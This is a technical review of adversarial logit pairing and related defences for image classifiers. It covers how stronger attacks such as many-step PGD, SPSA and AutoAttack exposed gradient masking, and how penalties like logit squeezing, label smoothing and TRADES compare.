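CLP and logit squeezing kept almost none of their apparent robustness. For logit squeezing on MNIST, the larger steps and higher step count reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0% with a single start, and the restarts then reduced it to 5.0%. Testing with only one of these changes would have overestimated the model's robustness. Switching to SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, would have overestimated it too, since SPSA left accuracy at 54.1% with one start.

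ALP did better. When Mosbach and colleagues added it to mixed adversarial training, accuracy under the strongest attack anyone had tried on these models rose by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. These gains are much smaller than the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues had reported on ImageNet.

When the model trained only on perturbed images, the penalty didn't help. It lowered accuracy on perturbed images by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR10. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised that accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images for each figure, so the 0.2-point gain amounts to two images.

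The fourth row of the table complicates the criticism of the model that Engstrom and colleagues tested. ALP without any cross-entropy loss on perturbed images reached 10.7% on CIFAR10, slightly more than ALP with that loss term and 3.4 points more than mixed adversarial training. It reached 88.9% on MNIST, close to the best result. Leaving out the term was therefore harmless on these two easier datasets, but the method fell below 1% on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the three and the most like full ImageNet.

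Mosbach and colleagues also tested the objection to targeted training examples. For the Tiny ImageNet results in the table, they had generated the training examples by targeting the least likely class, as Kannan and colleagues did for a model they released. When they switched to an untargeted attack, the accuracy of mixed adversarial training on perturbed images rose from 9.4% to 17.9%, and to 20.1% with ALP. They took this as confirmation, but when they trained on perturbed images only, the same switch lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, to 19.6%, which suggests that the training itself had gone badly.

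In mixed training, switching to a better training attack added 8.5 points. The penalty added 4.1 points with the original attack and 2.2 with the better one, but with the better attack it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 54.7% to 37.4%.

The Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released scored 31.8% under the default attack and 3.6% under the strongest. It may still have been useful for images that change gradually through noise, blur or weather effects. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that a public Tiny ImageNet model fine-tuned with ALP was much steadier than usual under such changes, with a 41% drop in a measure of how often the prediction flipped from one frame to the next. Nobody searches through these changes for the worst case, so a model can handle them well and still fail against PGD. Some of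 the steadiness may also come from pretraining, since Mosbach and colleagues describe the released model as fine-tuned from a network already trained on full ImageNet.

### How a distorted loss surface misleads an attack

If a model's loss rises smoothly towards the worst perturbation, a longer PGD attack would reduce its accuracy only slightly more than a shorter one. The large drops in accuracy for CLP and logit squeezing therefore suggest gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit but the gradient does not lead to them.

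Mosbach and colleagues looked for this directly by plotting the loss around individual images. They picked two random directions, each of which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, and computed the loss at many points on the plane they span. For the CLP model on MNIST, the resulting loss surface had many separate peaks.

Suppose that along one direction the loss is 0.1 at the clean image, rises to 0.4 at a distance of 5 levels, falls to 0.2 at 15 levels, and then rises to 3 at 60 levels. PGD with steps of 2.55 levels climbs to the small peak at 5 levels and stays near it, because the gradient beyond the peak points back toward it. The model still classifies the image correctly there. With a step of 50 levels, the attack jumps over the dip and lands on the slope of the high peak, where the model probably makes a mistake.

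Restarts also help, because an attack may succeed from only a few starting points. Suppose that only one random starting point in a thousand leads to a mistake. An attack from a single start fails 99.9% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 starts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses from 10,000 restarts on single images and found some images where only a good starting point led to a high loss. They marked a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.3, above which a mistake is certain. At that loss the correct digit has a probability of 0.1, so the nine others share 0.9, and at least one of them must be as probable as the correct one.

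Mądry and colleagues had seen no such outliers when they restarted PGD on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Their conclusion that PGD comes close to the worst case didn't hold for networks trained with a penalty on the logits.

Engstrom and colleagues found a milder distortion in the ImageNet ALP model. They plotted the loss along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random one. In some plots, the surface was bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the loss was lower close to the original image. Wiyatno and colleagues classify this as a form of gradient masking because the gradients near the starting point are small. This fits the observation that PGD needed more steps but eventually succeeded.

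A strange-looking loss surface does not prove that a model is weak, however. On MNIST, the model trained with ALP and with cross-entropy only on clean images had a surface with a peak at the input, which is a bad place for a gradient attack to start. Yet this model kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR10, the surface of the same kind of model looked suitable for gradient attacks, and restarts lowered accuracy by only one point, from 11.7% to 10.7%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether ALP's remaining gains are robustness or come from distortion that even their strongest attack could not overcome. More attacks could count against robustness by finding further adversarial examples, but they could not prove it.

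A more practical check is to keep increasing the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy levels off. If it is still falling, the last figure overstates the model's robustness. The 10-step test in the original ALP paper could not show whether accuracy had leveled off.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet without the penalty

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) showed that adversarial training could work well on ImageNet without the added penalty. The 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues measured for M-PGD had suggested that it barely worked by itself. Xie's team trained a larger network, ResNet-152, on perturbed images only, using a targeted 30-step attack with the same limit of 16 levels per pixel.

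The network classified 52.5% of ImageNet images correctly under a 10-step targeted attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack. It lost hardly any accuracy between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Its accuracy under 2,000 steps is higher than what Kannan and colleagues reported for ALP under 10 steps. Xie and colleagues caution that the two systems differ in their networks and implementation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

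Their main proposal was to add four blocks to the network that smooth its activations by averaging each location with others that resemble it. They had noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in the picture causes strong, noisy activations in the middle of the network, in irrelevant regions. The blocks raised accuracy to 55.7% against a 10-step attack and 42.6% against a 2,000-step attack. Plain adversarial training contributed far more to this accuracy than the blocks did, since an undefended network would score close to zero.

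It lowered accuracy on clean images to 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. The blocks recovered three of the lost percentage points. Training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, or roughly 6,700 processor-hours. Kannan and colleagues had used about 7,600, on slower hardware, so the better result did not come simply from more machines.

To find out what had made the difference, Xie and Yuille then trained the same ResNet-152 in several ways, with everything else fixed, and attacked each version for 2,000 steps. With a 30-step training attack, mixed adversarial training scored 20.9%, mixed training with ALP scored 23.0%, and training on perturbed images alone scored 39.2%. Adding ALP to mixed training raised the score by 2.1 points, while dropping the clean images raised it by 18.3.

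The cause turned out to be batch normalization, although the result seems to support Engstrom and colleagues' objection to the loss on clean images. Clean and perturbed images produce quite different activation statistics, and a mixture of the two describes neither well. When Xie and Yuille kept separate statistics for the two kinds of image, mixed training reached 38.3%, almost as much as training without clean images. Replacing batch normalization with a method that normalizes each image separately gave 39.0%. Clean images were harmful only when the network normalized them together with perturbed ones. Waseda and colleagues later normalized the two kinds of image separately when using their one-way penalty.

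Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of steps in the training attack. The next table gives the accuracies, all measured under the 2,000-step attack.

| Steps in training attack | Perturbed images only | Mixed | Mixed with ALP | Mixed, separate statistics | Mixed with ALP, separate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
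| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.2% | 32.9% |

Xie and Yuille say the original ALP work used 10 training steps. With 10 steps and ordinary batch normalization, adding ALP to mixed training improved the result by a tenth of a point, and the model had almost no robustness with or without ALP. The largest gain from ALP was 5.6 points, at 20 steps.

With separate statistics, the ALP penalty slightly improved accuracy under attack when the training attack was short, but lowered it by three points when the training attack was long. Xie and Yuille treat these differences as subtle. ALP may partly make up for a weak training attack and become unnecessary with a stronger one, but the differences are small and there is only one figure for each setting. In the 30-step case, ALP was slightly more accurate on clean images, with 65.9% against 64.4%.

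The problem with mixed batches is less severe on easier tasks. Xie and Yuille found that it disappeared on ImageNet when they halved the perturbation limit to 8 levels per pixel. They suggest that smaller perturbations and simpler datasets leave a smaller gap between clean and perturbed images. This helps explain why mixed training had looked adequate on MNIST and CIFAR10, and why results on those datasets poorly predicted results on ImageNet.

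### Standard attack suites

By 2019, the published accuracies for ALP on ImageNet ranged from 0.1% to 50.2% at the same perturbation limit, depending on the attack and the training settings. To judge a claim about a new defence, readers had to check the attack's number of steps, step size and number of restarts, which were usually chosen by the people who had proposed the defence.

AutoAttack, from 2020, replaced these choices with a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they run. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits. Another is a black-box attack, which needs no gradients and can therefore find adversarial examples that gradient masking would hide from PGD. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks. *RobustBench*, which introduced a public leaderboard of the same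 name, reports that a large study with AutoAttack almost always found lower robustness than the original publications had reported.

Results for the older defences vary widely in RobustBench's CIFAR10 table, which limits changes to 8 levels per pixel. As of April 2026, the table lists the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% they measured against 20 steps of PGD in 2017. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them published at major conferences, are listed at between 0.00% and 1.35%.

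The table does not include ALP, but it lists TRADES, a related method that penalises differences between predicted probabilities instead of logits, at 53.08%. Penalties on pairs of outputs can therefore contribute to robustness that withstands a standard suite of attacks, even though the original ALP results did not hold up.

The best model in the table is 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack and 93.68% accurate on clean images. Its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, also names extra data and larger networks as sources of progress, and says the main obstacle is the computation needed for the attacks during training.

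People can design a defence that happens to resist the four attacks in a fixed suite. *RobustBench* therefore invites outside evaluations with attacks adapted to a particular model, and its leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. These evaluations sometimes lower the accuracy considerably. One model based on differential equations has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% after evaluators also tried adversarial examples built on the simpler model underneath it. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators restarted the gradient-free attack 30 times. AutoAttack has made weak evaluations less common, but its figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

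Adversarial training has also remained the standard approach on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme for newer architectures and found that models cope better with types of perturbation they weren't trained on if they first process the image with a few convolutional layers instead of cutting it into patches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of one of these models on 1,000 ImageNet images. It classified 75.0% of clean images correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.5% and 40.0% for a model from 2020.

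These tests allow 4 levels of change per pixel, a quarter of the limit in the ALP experiments, and AutoAttack isn't limited to one target class, so the 53.6% is not directly comparable with the 39.2% of Xie and colleagues. We can still compare how much a stronger attack changes the result. These two models lost 2.5 and 3.7 points of accuracy when the attack changed from 100 steps of PGD to AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille's replication of ALP lost 36 points when PGD increased from 10 steps to 2,000.

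## How the penalty shrinks logits as well as aligning them

A model can reduce the squared distance between two sets of logits by making them more alike or by shrinking them all. Kannan and colleagues suspected that shrinking occurs in clean logit pairing, where the two images are unrelated. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), Summers and Dinneen found that it also occurs in adversarial logit pairing, and tried to measure how much of the method's benefit depends on it.

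### Two size terms and an inner product

Expanding the squared distance gives three terms:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + \lVert f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - 2\,f(x)\cdot f(\tilde{x})$$

The first two terms measure the size of each image's logits, so minimising them amounts to logit squeezing. The last term is the only one that compares the two images. It contains the inner product, which multiplies the two sets of logits class by class and adds up the results.

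For the cat photograph with clean logits (4, 1, 0) and perturbed logits (1, 3, 0), the size terms are 17 and 10 and the inner product is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. The penalty is 17 + 10 − 14 = 13, as before. Halving all the logits, to (2, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.5, 0), reduces the penalty to 3.25, but the model still predicts a cat for the clean image and a dog for the perturbed one. Halving the logits of every possible input would not change any predictions, so the same perturbations would still fool the model.

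Summers and Dinneen use a derivative to show this. If a factor γ scales all the logits, the penalty for this pair is 13γ². Its derivative with respect to γ is 26γ, which is positive whenever γ is positive, so gradient descent on the penalty reduces the scale. The same holds for every pair except those whose logits already agree, where the penalty is zero at any scale. Logit squeezing would still shrink those logits.

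The formula doesn't fully separate size from alignment. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities and the penalty unchanged but raises the size terms from 17 and 10 to 417 and 390, so these terms can't be used to work out how much of the penalty comes from size. The scale argument still holds, because halving the logits divides the penalty by four with or without the added 10.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) uses a simple formula to show why scaling down the logits cannot by itself make a model more robust. If the logits change roughly linearly with the pixels, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is the gap between two logits divided by the rate at which the attacker can close it. Suppose the cat logit leads the dog logit by 3 and the attacker can close the gap by 0.5 for each level of change per pixel. The attack then needs 6 levels. Halving the logits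 halves both the gap and the rate, so the attack still needs 6 levels. Experiments in the same paper found that adversarial training also shrinks the logit gap, but shrinks the gradients much more. Small logits in a robust model may therefore not be the cause of its robustness.

### What stops the logits from reaching zero

If the penalty were the only loss, a model could minimize it by setting every logit to zero. Cross-entropy prevents this, because with three classes, all-zero logits give each class a probability of one third and a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on every image.

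In a milder attack than before, the clean logits are (4, 1, 0) and the perturbed logits are (3, 2, 0), so the model predicts a cat both times. The table shows the loss at several scales, with λ = 0.5.

| Scale of the logits | Cross-entropy on both images | Penalty term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.09 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |

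If training could change only the scale, it would shrink these logits by about 40% and stop.

Summers and Dinneen go further and argue that the penalty's main contribution is to shrink the logits. Cross-entropy on the perturbed image already raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong ones, and they say that the adversarial training loss is typically about ten times as large as the pairing loss. The penalty's effect on the perturbed image is then mostly redundant, so its main effect is to make the model less confident on the clean image. In the first worked pair, however, the penalty term was 6.5 and the cross-entropy 2.24, so the argument applies only when the clean and perturbed logits are already much closer than they were there.

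### How much of the gain comes from smaller logits

To test this, Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR10 and limited perturbations to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, or just under 8 levels per pixel. The logits on clean test images had a variance of 8.31 with adversarial training and 4.02 with ALP, so a typical logit was about 30% closer to the average under ALP.

That result confirms that ALP shrinks logits, but not that the shrinking improves robustness. To test this, they added logit squeezing to adversarial training at various strengths and attacked each model with 10 steps of PGD. At the best strength, squeezing gave slightly more than half the improvement that ALP did. When they added squeezing to ALP, accuracy fell at every strength they tried.

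The second result is good evidence that the two methods overlap. If ALP worked only by aligning logits, a little squeezing should have helped it, as it helped adversarial training. The estimate of "half" is less certain. Squeezing could reach a similar accuracy through a different mechanism, and accuracy under a 10-step attack doesn't show whether a model resists perturbations or just has small logits that make PGD less effective.

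ALP has a single coefficient, λ, for both effects. Summers and Dinneen replaced its penalty with one that controls them separately:

$$h\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big) + \beta\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert^2+\lVert f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2\right)$$

Here β sets the amount of squeezing, and *h* compares the two outputs while affecting their size as little as possible. The chosen *h* is the cross-entropy between the two sets of predicted probabilities, which can still shrink the logits slightly if they differ a lot or enlarge them slightly if they are very similar. The right strength for *h* was hard to guess, so it was kept at a fixed fraction of the adversarial training loss throughout training. Under 10-step PGD, the new penalty scored 1.9 percentage points higher than ALP and 5.6 higher than adversarial training.

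They then combined it with mild label smoothing and a version of mixup. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on clean images, then under 20-step PGD.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | ALP | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 75.8% → 45.3% | 74.0% → 48.5% | 68.5% → 51.0% |
| CIFAR100 | 50.2% → 23.6% | 44.9% → 25.9% | 43.8% → 26.6% |
| SVHN | 85.3% → 38.0% | 82.5% → 38.6% | 83.6% → 39.4% |

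The combined method had the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets. On CIFAR10, it was 5.7 points more accurate than adversarial training under attack but 7.3 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR100, ALP lost more than twice as much clean accuracy as it gained under attack.

### An attack that estimates the gradient from outputs

If smaller logits merely hinder PGD, an attack that doesn't follow the model's gradient should remove some of the advantage. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) builds such an attack from SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a general optimisation method that needs only the model's outputs.

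SPSA draws a random pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel value. It adds a small multiple of the pattern to the image, subtracts the same multiple from the original image, and records the correct logit's lead over the highest other logit each time. Suppose the lead is 1.9 after adding one level of the pattern and 2.1 after subtracting it. The estimated slope is (1.9 − 2.1)/2, or −0.1 per level, for every pixel marked +1, and +0.1 for every pixel marked −1. One pattern gives almost no information about any single pixel, because all the pixels change at once, but the errors tend to cancel when the attack averages the estimates over many patterns. The attack then takes a step that should reduce the lead, projects the image back into the allowed region as PGD does, and draws new patterns.

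SPSA measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so it can step across small bumps, whereas the gradient describes the loss only in an infinitely small neighbourhood. SPSA also works when the gradient is zero or parts of the model have no gradient. Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks of this sort to reduce the accuracy of PixelDefend, an earlier defence on CIFAR10, from 75% to below 10%.

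Summers and Dinneen ran SPSA and a 1,000-step PGD attack on their CIFAR10 models:

| Training | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, clean images only | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The longer PGD attack hardly affected ALP, a much better result than the collapse on ImageNet. But under SPSA, ALP's lead over adversarial training fell from 3.2 points to 0.7, and the combined method's lead fell from 5.7 points to 2.5.

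Summers and Dinneen conclude that both methods probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD can't detect, but that a real gain remains. Most of ALP's lead in this experiment was probably due to gradient masking, and the remaining 0.7 points are too few to establish a benefit. The SPSA test used only 1,000 images, so the difference is seven images, which could easily be chance. Both accuracies are also upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower one more than the other. The combined method's lead of 25 images is stronger evidence of a gain, but it also reflects label smoothing and mixup.

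The SPSA tests by Mosbach and colleagues agree with this result, although they allowed perturbations twice as large. When Mosbach and colleagues trained on perturbed CIFAR10 images only, as Summers and Dinneen had for their adversarial training and ALP models, accuracy under SPSA was 11.7% with ALP and 11.8% without it. When they trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, accuracy under SPSA was 14.9% with ALP and 11.4% without it, and ALP kept most of this lead against their strongest PGD attack. Any real benefit from ALP may therefore depend on having clean images in training.

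SPSA is not always the stronger test, as the earlier results for logit squeezing showed.

### Label smoothing as a defence

Label smoothing also limits the size of logits, and it can make a model look much more robust than it is. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, explain the effect through the gap between the correct logit and the others. With ordinary labels, increasing the gap always lowers the cross-entropy a little, so training keeps widening it. A smoothed label gives the wrong classes some probability, so the loss rises again once the gap is too large.

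Suppose label smoothing sets the target probability to 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the nine others. The loss is lowest when the model gives exactly these probabilities, which requires a logit gap of ln(0.25/0.083), or about 1.1. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR10 model with this amount of smoothing and found that its logits spanned about 1.2, compared with about 20 without smoothing.

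Smoothing requires no adversarial examples and barely reduced the model's clean accuracy, from 87.4% to 86.9%. Accuracy under PGD was 41.7% with 10 steps, close to the 46.1% from adversarial training, but fell to 34.4% with 20 steps and 7.2% with 1,000. On CIFAR100 and SVHN, the model didn't look robust even at 20 steps, with accuracies of 0.2% and 1.3%.

Fu and colleagues got a more extreme result with a larger network and heavier smoothing. Their CIFAR10 model classified 74.8% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained model. They then tried an attack that picks starting points with very different logits and restarts 20 times. This attack reduced the smoothed model's accuracy to 0.15% and the adversarially trained model's to 49.1%.

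The evidence on black-box attacks is mixed. Summers and Dinneen generated adversarial examples on five kinds of model and tested them on a separately trained, smoothed model. The smoothed model's lowest accuracy was 66.7%, over 10 points higher than any other defence's lowest. Running the attack for 1,000 steps on another smoothed model reduced accuracy only from 67.3% to 60.8%. However, Fu and colleagues report that smoothing does not protect against adversarial examples transferred from an ordinarily trained model.

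Label smoothing can also inflate the results of adversarial training, which makes it a closer parallel to ALP. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that adding label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%. The gain disappeared under their own attack, where accuracy was 44.7% without smoothing and 44.5% with it.

According to *Imbalanced Gradients*, an attack tries to lower the correct logit and raise a wrong one at the same time. If the gradients for these goals conflict and one is much larger, PGD follows the larger one even where the other would make the model misclassify the input. The paper's attack pursues each goal separately for the first 20 steps and then both together. The paper attributes the problem in smoothed models to training that makes the wrong classes' logits nearly equal, which reduces their gradients.

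### When the scale itself misleads the attack

The scale of the logits affects PGD even though PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Scaling the logits changes the probabilities, and the gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. With logits of 4 for the correct class, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, dog gets 2.7 times the weight of horse. With logits a tenth as large, the ratio is only 1.1, so the attack pushes towards both classes almost equally instead of concentrating on the easier one.

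Very large logits cause a different failure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, point out that the gradient approaches zero when the probability of the correct class is close to 1, and that limited numerical precision may round it to exactly zero. They attacked a CIFAR10 model for which this happened at nearly every pixel, and PGD had little effect. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made PGD much more effective.

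Their remedy is a loss for the attacker that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct logit minus the largest other logit, and the denominator is the largest logit minus the third-largest. For the cat with logits (4, 1, 0), the loss is −3/4. Halving the logits leaves the loss unchanged, at −1.5/2 = −3/4, but raises cross-entropy from 0.07 to 0.31. For the perturbed logits (1, 3, 0), the loss is +2/3, and a positive value means the model has made a mistake.

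*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined the logits of several published CIFAR10 defences and found one model with unusually large values and another with values close to zero. Both were considerably less robust against strong attacks than against standard PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found another case of masking that was hard to detect without rescaling the logits during the attack.

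The problem persisted in 2025, when *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested models that read marks on ballots. It found that two of them made predictions so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. A modified DLR loss overcame this.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained a network on clean CIFAR10 images with its logits divided by 100 inside the softmax, then removed the division for testing. Accuracy was 95.05% on clean images and 94.29% under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. The PGD result would be over 20 points better than the best model in RobustBench's table for the same limit. But accuracy was only 37.32% under an attack that uses the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy.

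Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD result to the gradient pointing towards all wrong classes at once. They acknowledge that the model does not resist targeted attacks, and they count the DLR attack among these because it picks out a single rival class. The vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein described is probably a simpler explanation. A network whose logits are divided by 100 in training has to produce very large logits to become confident, so once the division is removed, the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. Xuan and colleagues also divided the logits on clean images during adversarial training and raised accuracy from 42.6% to as much as 49.2%, but they report this gain only under 20-step PGD.

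*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defends a model by deliberately changing the scale of its logits, multiplying them by a new random positive number at each query. The predicted class stays the same, but the scores fluctuate, which can disrupt black-box attacks that compare scores to decide how to change the input. Every adversarial example still fools the model, however, and a white-box attacker can leave out the random factor.

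## Other ways to measure the gap between two outputs

The squared distance between logits can change even when the model's predicted probabilities do not. In the running example, the clean cat photograph has logits (4, 1, 0), the perturbed version has (1, 3, 0), and their squared distance is 13. Adding 1 to every perturbed logit gives (2, 4, 1). The probabilities stay the same, so a penalty computed from them would not change, but the squared distance rises to 4 + 9 + 1 = 14.

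Models can also be trained to match probabilities or features instead of logits. Features are the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from the image, and the last layer turns them into logits. Two images with equal features have equal logits, and equal logits give equal probabilities, but neither implication holds in reverse. For example, a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which its features can change without affecting any logit. Pairing features is therefore the strictest of the three options, followed by pairing logits and then pairing probabilities.

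### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) interprets the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the extra code length needed to encode samples from *p* with a code designed for *q*. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The clean photograph has probabilities (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the perturbed one (0.114, 0.844, 0.042). The three terms are 1.97, −0.13 and −0.02, so the divergence is 1.82. Swapping the two distributions gives 2.24, because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum.

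Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry. It compares each distribution with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, and takes the mean of the two results:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

For the cat this is 0.40. It can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however different the two predictions are.

| Measure | Original pair | 1 added to each perturbed logit | All logits doubled |
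|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between logits | 13 | 14 | 52 |
| KL, clean distribution first | 1.82 | 1.82 | 3.99 |
| KL, perturbed distribution first | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5.79 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Doubling the logits quadruples the squared distance, so a few images with large logits can dominate the average over a batch. The ceiling on Jensen-Shannon divergence prevents this, but it also makes the gradient fade as the predictions move far apart. *SoftCLIP* (2023), which trains models to match images with captions, reports that Jensen-Shannon divergence made training unstable and instead uses the mean of the two KL divergences, which would be 2.03 for the cat. Those models were not under adversarial attack, so this is only weak evidence about which measure suits adversarial training.

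### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues used KL divergence to pair predictions in 2017, a year before adversarial logit pairing. They designed virtual adversarial training (VAT) to lower the error on ordinary test images when only a few images in a dataset have labels. VAT looks for the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, then trains the model to reduce that divergence. Neither step needs a label, so VAT can use unlabelled images, unlike an attack that raises the loss for the correct class.

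ALP shares only the last of these steps, since its attack raises the cross-entropy and not the gap between the two outputs.

Kannan and colleagues tried VAT on MNIST while developing ALP. VAT improved on plain adversarial training, but ALP did consistently better over several settings, and still did better when they reversed the direction of the KL divergence. They give no figures for these comparisons. They suggest ALP may do better because KL divergence can have gradients close to zero, or because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change KL divergence, whereas ALP also pulls the two sets of logits towards the same mean. In the cat example, the means are 5/3 and 4/3, and removing that difference reduces the squared distance only from 13 to 12.67.

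ALP may also have beaten VAT under PGD because it shrinks logits, an effect Summers and Dinneen later found. The result therefore doesn't show which penalty is better.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used a loss much like VAT's to defend against attacks. They call their method TRADES. It starts from an exact decomposition of the error under attack:

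$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cross it.

On CIFAR10, with changes of up to about 8 levels per pixel, the TRADES model misclassified 15.1% of clean images and 43.4% under 20-step PGD, which leaves a boundary error of 28.3%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of clean images and 53.0% under the same attack, for a boundary error of 40.3%. TRADES therefore accepted 2.4 points more natural error in return for about 12 points less boundary error. (Both boundary errors are lower bounds, since PGD may have missed some perturbations.)

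Gradient descent can't minimise these errors directly, because an error count changes in jumps. Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth quantities that bound them from above. Their proof covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a model that gives each input a single score *f*(*x*), whose sign is the prediction:

$$R_{\text{rob}}-R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi-R^*_\phi\right)+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)\,f(x')}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

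The left side is the robust error minus the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve. *R*<sub>φ</sub> is the average of a surrogate loss φ on clean inputs, and *R*\*<sub>φ</sub> is its lowest possible value. The function ψ<sup>−1</sup> converts excess surrogate loss into excess classification error. For the hinge loss, φ(*a*) = max(0, 1 − *a*), ψ<sup>−1</sup> leaves the value unchanged.

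The last term controls the boundary error. If a perturbation crosses the boundary, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) have opposite signs and their product is negative. With the hinge loss, λ = 1, a clean score of 2 and a perturbed score of −0.5, the product is −1 and the loss is 2. If the worst perturbed score is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.6 and the loss is zero. Every boundary error has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss can't be smaller than the share of boundary errors.

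Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that it is almost exact for some data and some model. They checked it on the task of telling handwritten ones from threes, where the bound exceeded the robust error by less than 0.007. The robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large.

For more than two classes, the method minimises

$$L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

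where the second *L* compares the two outputs and contains no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as a KL divergence and describes the attack as a few steps of PGD on that same divergence. The coefficient λ divides the penalty here, so a smaller λ means a stronger penalty, the reverse of the convention in ALP.

The gap and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack can't start there. TRADES first adds a little Gaussian noise to the image. With more than two classes and PGD in place of an exact maximum, the theorem still motivates the method, but its guarantee no longer applies.

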